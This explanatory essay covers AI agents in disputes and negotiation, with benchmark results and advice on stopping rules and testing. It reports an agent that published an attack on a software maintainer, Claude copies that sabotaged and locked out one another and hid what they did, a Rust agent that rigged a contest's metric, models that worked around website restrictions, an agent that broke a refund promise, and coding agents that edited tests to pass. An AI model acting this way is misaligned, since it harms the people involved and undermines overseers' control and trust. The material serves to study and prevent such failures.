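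The 59 hours of activity are good evidence against a human posing as an AI, but much weaker evidence about who chose to attack. An operator could have typed one sentence in the eighth hour and done nothing else, and the activity record would look the same. Shambaugh's 75% estimate therefore rests largely on the operator's account and on how well the instructions explain the agent's behaviour.

Whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's orders matters to anyone designing a stopping rule. If it acted alone, a rule against writing about individuals might have prevented the post. If the operator ordered the post, they could have overridden any rule they had written, and only the model's developer or the website could have stopped them. Shambaugh argues that the distinction makes little difference to the rest of us, since targeted harassment has become easy either way.

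### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had to convert one Python program, each into a different language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

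At most one agent could get its way. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and defended their own, with increasingly aggressive methods, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
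- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or weren't settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

That figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before undoing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. A company that records only how disputes end would similarly miss the harm to the relationship if its agent threatened the vendor, apologised and then got the contract renewed.

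In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed the harmful code they had written, apologised, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Asking a human was right because the agents couldn't know which of the three languages the program's owners wanted.

The experiment used only identical copies, which probably exaggerates both retaliation and peacemaking. In the same research, Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate version of a project the same name. If one copy answers suspected sabotage with sabotage, the other two probably will too, while three copies inclined to make peace will do so easily. A Mythos 5 agent facing two agents from other companies might reach a truce much less often than 98% of the time.

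### The contest that one agent tried to tilt

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up what their users had asked for.

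The tournament ended the conflict, and a performance test is a more sensible way to choose a language than seeing who can lock out whom. But the contestant with the most to gain helped choose the test. A test of how easily the owners' staff could maintain the program might have produced a different winner.

The losing agents also had no clear authority to concede. A user may ask for Go because every engineer in the office knows it, and a faster Rust program is no use if nobody there can repair it. The agents could have run the tournament, sent the results to their users as evidence, and let them decide.

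The same problem could arise if the company and the vendor tied the price cap to an inflation index. A consumer price index would favour the company, while a wage index would favour the vendor, so whoever picks the index largely sets the cap. Neither side should choose the index alone, but if they can't agree on one, they will just be arguing about the index instead of the cap.

### Why the agents escalated

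The matplotlib agent and the three coding agents treated an obstacle as an attack. Shambaugh had given a reason for closing the request, but the agent attributed the closure to his ego. In Anthropic's experiment, the mistaken belief became true, because an agent that sabotages another it wrongly thinks is hostile soon makes it hostile. An agent negotiating the support contract could make the same mistake if the vendor writes "5% is our standard cap". It may read this as a hard-nosed tactic when the salesperson is only describing company policy. Telling the agent at the start that the other side has its own instructions may help, though this is a guess.

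The agents also took their instructions too literally. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person takes to include the right size and a reasonable price. An instruction to convert a program to Rust presumably doesn't permit sabotaging someone else's work, and an instruction to get a 3% cap doesn't permit losing the vendor over it.

Nobody had told the agents what to do if they lost, either. The matplotlib agent's job, as its operator described it, was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The description didn't cover what to do after a refusal. In Anthropic's experiment, at least two of the three agents were bound to fail. If an agent's task can end only in success, the agent keeps going after a refusal because the task is unfinished. It can end the dispute by splitting the difference, trading or tossing a coin only if it is allowed to. The company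 should therefore describe an acceptable failure: "If the vendor refuses three times, take its best offer within your authority and report it. You have then completed the task."

We can't tell from the matplotlib incident which of these causes mattered most, because all were present at once, along with a boastful persona. Anthropic's results suggest that instructions are only part of the explanation, since every model had the same conflicting tasks and some ended them far better than others. Anthropic attributes the worst spirals, which occurred in the two older models, to a failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It also acknowledges a tension between wanting agents to finish tasks unsupervised and wanting them to stop and defer when something is unclear.

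### Spending more because much has been spent

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already put a lot in, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a dispute, the term refers to the effort a side puts in, not the pressure it puts on its counterpart, though an agent that keeps arguing because it has already sent ten wasted messages may well press harder too.

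In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and ran 6,500 trials. The model played a financial executive who puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. People tend to give a failing division the most money when they chose it themselves.

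| The model's position | What it did |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone, after its own choice had failed | Gave the failing division $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Deciding alone, after a predecessor's choice had failed | Gave the failing division $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Advising an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division | Supported the plan in none of 500 trials |
| Discussing with a second copy, with one of them in charge | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
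| Discussing with a second copy, as equals | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| Playing an executive who had championed the failing division for 20 years | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

When the model decided alone, it gave slightly less to its own failure than to one it had inherited, which is the opposite of what people do. It escalated when it worked with an equal or played the role of someone whose pride was at stake.

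The results for pairs should be read with caution because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the same two numbers, 46.2% and 99.2%, as the average share of the money that went to one division. Those should average about 73% across all the trials, but the paper reports 49%. The last result is also hard to interpret because the executive in the story owned stock options tied to the failing division and had a child's college fees to pay, so the model may have been acting out self-interest as much as loyalty to past spending. Barkett and colleagues compared that result with an even split rather than with the same story without those pressures.

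Other evidence, however, suggests that even a model on its own can be swayed by sunk costs. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when someone mentioned the money already spent, although the expected value favoured stopping. This error may depend on the model and the wording, so a company can't assume that its agent won't make it.

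A company can take some simple precautions. It can leave past effort out of the question it asks the agent, such as "Is one more message worth $42?" instead of "We've spent nine messages on this, should we continue?" It can avoid personas such as "our toughest negotiator, who has never lost a clause", which resemble both the proud executive and the programming god. It also shouldn't rely on a second copy of the agent as a check if the two must agree as equals, since they may persuade each other to continue for another round.

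### When to halt the agent

Both cases gave signs of trouble that an observer could have spotted without judging who was right.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What it would look like in the support contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's target shifts from the point to the person | The matplotlib agent searched Shambaugh's record and wrote about his insecurity | The agent looks into the salesperson's career, or calls them greedy |
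| It opens a new channel after a final answer | The matplotlib agent moved from the closed request to its blog | It writes to the vendor's director after the salesperson's final refusal |
| It works around a restriction | The coding agents disguised their programs so that the others wouldn't remove them | It has used its three messages on the price cap, so it asks for 3% again in a message about training |
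| Its effort exceeds the value at stake | The matplotlib agent spent two hours on a "war" over seven microseconds | It sends a fifth message about the price cap |

Some innocent behaviour resembles the first two signs. Looking up job titles is harmless, because the agent may need to find out who at the vendor can change a standard clause. The company should stop the agent once it starts to speculate about someone's motives. An appeal doesn't count as a new channel if the other side offers one, as health insurers do for denied claims. An answer is final only if the person who gave it had the authority to give it.

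Working around a restriction is rarely innocent, and it is a reason to halt the agent however little is at stake. The behaviour also occurs outside experiments with rival agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's October disclosure that Claude models had worked around restrictions on outside websites, after which Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. An agent that evades a three-message limit over $180 may also evade the rule against giving up the right to sue, and then the company using it can't rely on any part of the agent's mandate.

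At $42 a message, five messages about the price cap cost $210, which is more than the $180 the cap is worth even if the agent is certain to win. For the liability clause, the cost first exceeds the clause's worth at the twenty-second message. A good stopping rule will normally end a dispute much sooner than these upper limits.

The company should count messages, not the agent's running costs. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed to run jobs on a shared system with limited capacity. Each request cost its sender almost nothing, and in one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

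The first sign can also come early enough to prevent the damage. The matplotlib agent looked up Shambaugh's record before it wrote a word about him, so stopping then would have prevented the post. In a later comment, the agent said it was instructed not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers only after the incident. Shambaugh thinks the comment is too confused to rely on, but the operator also reports stepping in only after the attack was public.

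While the old contract is still running, halting an agent by mistake costs only $8 for the interruption. With a $3,000 surplus at risk, halting is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is about to make the deal fail exceeds about 1 in 375.

The agent shouldn't be the only one watching for these signs. The matplotlib agent recorded its "Counterattack" in plain words on a public website, and its operator let it carry on. The coding agents hid what they were doing from one another, so their reports might not have helped much. Ordinary software can count the messages on each clause and hold any message to a new recipient until the manager approves it, without having to judge whether 3% is fair.

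An agent that halts should stop sending messages on every channel, including apologies. The manager can then read the vendor's last answer, withdraw anything the agent shouldn't have sent and write to the salesperson personally. The matplotlib agent's apology was a weaker remedy because anyone searching for Shambaugh's name could still find the attack.

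## How tests and training reward persistence

Suppose the company tests two agents on the price cap. Agent A wins $150 in 12 rounds, and agent B wins $110 in 3. Which did better depends on how much the company deducts for each round.

| Charge per round | Agent A nets | Agent B nets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150 | $110 |
| $0.10 for computing | $148.80 | $109.70 |
| $5 | $90 | $95 |
| $10 | $30 | $80 |
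| $42, the full cost estimated earlier | −$354 | −$16 |

The agent that comes out ahead changes at about $4.44 a round. At $42 a round, both agents should have accepted the vendor's 5% offer immediately. A company that compares agents by money won will choose A, and a developer that trains a model on that measure will push it towards A's habits.

### What a charge for delay does to the ranking

Liang and Xu scored the same negotiations with and without a penalty for delay. They ran 9,840 negotiations in all. In the core set, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds when 1.25 would have been efficient.

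A discount factor penalized delay by shrinking the value of a deal with each round. At 0.9, a contract worth $3,000 in the first round is worth $2,700 in the second and $2,430 in the third. With this discounting, delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how impatient the two sides were.

Those losses are large because each round was charged at 10% of the surplus. For the support contract, that is $300 a round, about seven times the $42 estimate. At $42, the 1.73 extra rounds would cost the company about $73, or 2.4% of its surplus. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, not as an estimate of what delay costs a real firm.

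The charge changes the models' ranking. Without it, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 get nearly the same share of the possible surplus, 98.7% and 98.2%, but Qwen3-Max takes 3.75 rounds on average and GPT-5.2 takes 2.68. With the charge, GPT-5.2 keeps 76.9% and Qwen3-Max only 50.8%, the lowest of all nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model that settles quickly, ranks first.

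The strongest models created more value by using their extra rounds to adjust the quantity and price after a proposal was refused, while weaker models tended to settle on a rough first offer. But extra rounds didn't always create value. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did in the opposite pairing, and earned $931 instead of $680. Mixing the two models barely changed the total value, so GPT-5.2's gain came mostly at GPT-5-mini's expense. The agent's principal benefits from that gain, but an evaluator who sees only a longer negotiation can't tell whether the agent was improving the contract or taking more from the counterpart.

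An agent that thinks longer can negotiate with fewer messages. When researchers gave GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget, its negotiations got shorter, with no significant change in the value created or in how the sides divided it.

### Patience as a setting

Liang and Xu also tested what happens when the patience in an agent's prompt differs from its principal's real tolerance for delay. They gave agents discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and worked out what each choice earned a principal whose true factor was 0.9.

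As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the honest setting, but when the principal's true factor was 0.7, seven of them did best with a prompt that overstated the principal's patience. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their principal, probably because they settled sooner.

The company is a buyer, so it might gain by telling its agent to hurry. But the researchers told both agents both discount factors, whereas the vendor can't read the company's prompt. They also picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which makes the gain look larger. The company would have to try two or three settings on its own model.

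Removing any mention of delay from the prompt had a clearer effect. Negotiations grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, while the combined value for the two sides stayed about the same.

### A counterpart that greedy demands can't drive away

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 language models on TERMS-Bench, the newest large test of negotiating agents. Each model haggled over a price 1,800 times against a program that made its decisions with fixed formulas and used a language model only to put them into words. The researchers therefore knew the program's limit in every negotiation and could tell whether a poor result was the agent's fault.

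In 1,200 of the negotiations, a price existed that suited both sides. In the other 600, none did, and the agent should have left. The researchers scored the two groups separately. The table shows some results for the first group, where failing to agree counted as zero.

| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the available gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
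| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple program that concedes 30% of its remaining room each time | 99.9% | 39% |
| Simple program that concedes 1% each time | 92.2% | 27% |

The deal rate says almost nothing about the better models. Doubao closed more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 and got much less from them.

This test penalizes persistence only lightly. From the halfway point on, the counterpart can walk away, but only if the agent's latest offer is worse than the counterpart's limit. Prices in the main test span $100. By the published formula, an offer $5 beyond the limit carries about a 5% risk of a walkout at halfway and 18% in the last round. At $10 beyond, the risks are 18% and 50%. An offer within the limit carries no risk of a walkout, however much it favors the agent and however often the agent repeats it.

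A dispute over a small point is nearly always of this last kind. The vendor can afford a 3% cap but would rather have 5%. In TERMS-Bench, asking again would carry no risk of breakdown, which lowers the cost of the message in the one-round test from $42 to $12. The expected gain is $36, which is more than $12 but less than $42, so an agent that had learned from this counterpart would press when it should stop.

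The counterpart's other habits also favour waiting. Its offers can only get better for the agent, and it concedes less when the agent has just conceded. The exception is that an aggressive counterpart becomes less likely to accept if the agent has hardly moved. For an offer it would otherwise accept half the time, its chance of accepting falls to about 38%, or 23% for the most hostile type. With most conciliatory counterparts, the chance instead rises from 50% to about 60%.

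The main score doesn't penalize extra rounds either, so it's unsurprising that the three models that captured the most also negotiated the longest. But persistence seems to help in TERMS-Bench only when the agent also makes sensible offers. The simple program that conceded 1% at a time did worse than the one that conceded 30%.

In a smaller extension, the researchers did charge each agent a fixed amount per round as it ran a business through a series of deals. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions, and Grok 4.20 in one of four. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, two of the three longest negotiators, finished among the five that survived every session, with between $380 and $443. They could still afford to negotiate at length at that charge. The ranking is rough because there were so few sessions, and the counterpart still took no offence at a reasonable demand.

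Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents learn about the other side as they negotiate by asking them each round to estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude. For every leading model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. The agents apparently learned little from exchanging prices, which weakens the common defence that another round will be informative and gives another reason to spend a round on a direct question instead.

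### Deals that shouldn't happen

Judged only by whether they signed, the models did very well on the 600 impossible deals. Twelve of the 13 signed none, and Qwen3.6-Plus signed one. In a version with real products and prices from Amazon, none of the 11 models tested agreed to an impossible deal.

Depending on the model, the agent itself ended between 6% and 100% of those negotiations. In nearly all the rest, the counterpart walked out or the rounds ran out. An agent that argued until the last round got the same perfect score for avoiding bad deals as one that saw the problem early and left. Arguing to the end was reasonable because extra rounds carried no penalty, but a company whose staff have to read the messages would want the agent that leaves early.

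Counting agreements as successes also hides the opposite fault, accepting terms that an agent should refuse. In Liang and Xu's core experiment, one side made a loss in about 6.5% of negotiations, although the prompts told both agents to refuse such terms. Those contracts still count towards the 98.9% agreement rate. The weakest group of models accepted loss-making terms 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6% and the strongest never.

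In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations, and 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. Telling such an agent to be more or less willing to walk away would fix only one of these faults. It needs software that checks whether a contract is profitable before it signs.

### Agents that concede too much

Some experiments found agents giving in too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026; results first released in September 2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. They ran the same games with 216 people, two language models from 2024, and a program that estimated what the others would accept and asked for as much as it could.

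The people generally offered about one chip for each chip they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and proposed some trades that would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. In the three-chip game, GPT-4o groups still captured 62% of the possible gains, about the same as the people's 59%, because what one copy gave away, another gained. A tougher opponent would have accepted the generous offers without making any in return.

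The purpose-built program made demands that the others frequently refused, and it earned the most, up to 80% of the possible gains. It risked only a turn by asking, because every game gave each player three proposals and nobody could leave or remember a greedy offer in a later game. The researchers warn that frequent rejections could be harmful where reputation matters. So this study shows that the models missed possible gains, but it can't show how much of those gains was worth pursuing.

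The house-sale experiment from December 2025, *LLM Rationalis?*, gives only mixed support. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People usually settled at $230,000. When selling, three of the four small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions, and two of the four typically sold at exactly that price. But as buyers, the same models barely raised their offers. Each model was negotiating with itself, so the same weights produced both behaviors.

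"Too soft" and "too tough" are therefore poor descriptions of a model, since how well it bargains can depend on whether it is buying or selling. Liang and Xu found this difference in newer models too. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. When Qwen3-Max sold to leading models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only about 27%. A company that tests a model only as a buyer learns very little about how it would bargain as a seller.

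The counterpart's tone also affects how well agents negotiate. In TERMS-Bench, every model captured less when the counterpart's wording gave honest clues about its attitude than when the wording was neutral. The loss reached about six percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led agents to give away too much, while pressure made them behave erratically. A useful test should vary the vendor's tone while keeping its limits the same.

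### Final balances and impossible tasks

General tests of AI agents can reward pettiness without mentioning negotiation. In Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a small refund and then didn't pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted.

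The agent was right by that score, because a refund of a few dollars lowers the final balance and the simulation ends before a lost customer has cost much. A real shop would face the customer's next complaint. The agent also broke a promise, which makes this case different from pressing too long on a price cap. A larger penalty for lost goodwill would make this less common, but a broken promise should not count as good play, however much profit it brings. A test needs to report dishonesty separately from the balance.

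*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often coding agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Each task has a written specification and automatic checks that contradict it, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification, for instance by editing the checks. Leading models of the time often did this. When the researchers let the agent stop and flag the problem for a human, GPT-5 cheated on about a tenth of the tasks, down from about half.

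That is good evidence for giving an agent an acceptable way to fail, though it comes from coding. In a negotiation, a referral would serve the same purpose as the flag. Without that option, an agent may also describe a refusal as a partial success.

### What a training reward teaches

A developer can train a negotiating agent by reinforcement learning, letting it negotiate many times and strengthening whatever behaviour earned the most reward. The reward is like a test score, except that training uses it to change the agent, not only to rank it.

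Whether an agent learns to send the vendor one more message depends on how it is rewarded. The table shows the average change in reward from sending that message under four plausible rewards, using the earlier figures of a 20% chance of winning and a 1% risk of breakdown.

| What the reward counts | Payment term | Price cap | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a signed contract, 0 for none | Concede | Concede | Concede |
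| Dollars won on the disputed clause | Press (+$8) | Press (+$36) | Press (+$180) |
| Gain over the rival's offer, 0 for walking away | Concede (−$22) | Press (+$6) | Press (+$150) |
| The same gain, minus $12 for time and goodwill | Concede (−$34) | Concede (−$6) | Press (+$138) |

If every signed contract counts as a success, pressing can only lower the agent's reward. It adds a 1% chance of failure, and better terms earn nothing extra, so the agent gives up even the liability clause. It would also sign a renewal at $15,500, which is $500 worse than the rival's offer. If the reward is instead the dollars won on the clause, the agent presses too much. It earns zero whether it concedes the clause or the renewal collapses, so it isn't penalized for losing the $3,000 contract.

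Scoring a walk-away as zero keeps the agent from signing bad contracts. Signing at $15,500 earns −$500 and leaving earns nothing, so the agent leaves. A $1,000 penalty for failing to agree would undo this, because the agent would then lose less by signing. Even with a score of zero for walking away, the agent still presses on small points such as the price cap, because the reward leaves out the purchasing manager's two minutes and the harm to next year's renewal.

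The counterpart the agent practices against matters as much as the reward. If that counterpart never leaves over a demand it could afford, as in TERMS-Bench, the $30 breakdown cost disappears from every row, and the agent learns to press on the price cap even under the last reward.

Nobody has shown which rewards produced the habits of today's models. Qian and colleagues suspect that developers trained the generous ones on cooperative dialogues, where smooth agreement earns approval. That may be part of the explanation, but Liang and Xu's results suggest that training didn't affect all models in the same way. When the same model played both sides with the same prompts, buyers took an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. If ordinary training for helpfulness made all models generous in the same way, the three companies' models should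 favor the same side. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the reward used to train them.

### A test plan for one's own agent

A company can't change how a developer trained its model, but it can test the agent before assigning it 300 suppliers. It can take the test scenarios from old renewals and have a second model play the salesperson.

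Tests should vary the stakes, because the agent's effort should depend on the value of the point and the surplus it already has. The one-round test gives the right answer for six versions of the same dispute, assuming the vendor has already refused once.

| Surplus if the company signs | $40 point | $180 point | $900 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Stop | Stop | Press |
| $300 | Stop | Press | Press |

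An agent that sends four messages in all six cases isn't weighing anything. The $180 column is the most informative because only the surplus differs between its two rows. The company should also change the vendor's tone while keeping the figures fixed and check that the number of messages stays about the same.

Tests should include both impossible deals and impossible points. In an impossible deal, the vendor won't go below $15,500 and the agent should recommend the rival. The company should record who ended the talks and after how many messages, since the lack of a signature proves little. Impossible points are more common in practice. For example, the vendor can't change the 5% cap, but the contract is still worth $3,000. The agent should accept the cap, or refer it if the mandate requires, and finish the renewal. An agent that has learned to leave when it meets a firm refusal might abandon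 the whole contract instead. TERMS-Bench can't test this because its negotiations have only one issue.

Tests should include a vendor that asks for $1,900 at once in one version and for ten charges of $190 in another. The agent should concede about the same total in both.

The company can subtract $42 for each message the agent sends: $30 for the 1% chance that the simulated vendor walks away, at a loss of $3,000, and $12 for time and goodwill. Subtracting the expected $30 gives the same average as having the vendor walk away at random, without the noise that a rare, large loss adds. With random walkaways, the company would need nearly 10,000 trials to measure the average loss per message to within about $6 either way. The company should compare results at $5, $10 and $42, because if a ranking changes with the charge, as A and B's does, no single figure should be trusted. It should also count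 how often the agent reopens a settled clause, since an agent tuned to send fewer messages may just put four arguments into one long email.

The MIT contest scored speed and impressions as well as money, but not later dealings. The company can measure willingness to deal again by adding a second meeting to its own test. The model playing the salesperson keeps the transcript of the first meeting and, a year later, chooses between this customer and an equally profitable new one. If the agent's usual style lowers the renewal rate by five percentage points, the company loses $150 in next year's surplus alone. About 1,200 simulated renewals for each style would be enough to reliably detect a drop of that size from 75%, which is far more than the company could run with real suppliers. But a model playing a salesperson may forgive things that a person wouldn't, so a few real salespeople should also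 rate some of the transcripts.

Tests should use more than one model as the vendor. When Liang and Xu switched the seller to another company's model, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, so an agent tuned against one opponent may look much tougher or softer against the next. They also expect results for particular models to go out of date as developers update those models. The company should keep its scenarios and rerun them whenever the model changes, even if the agent's instructions have not.
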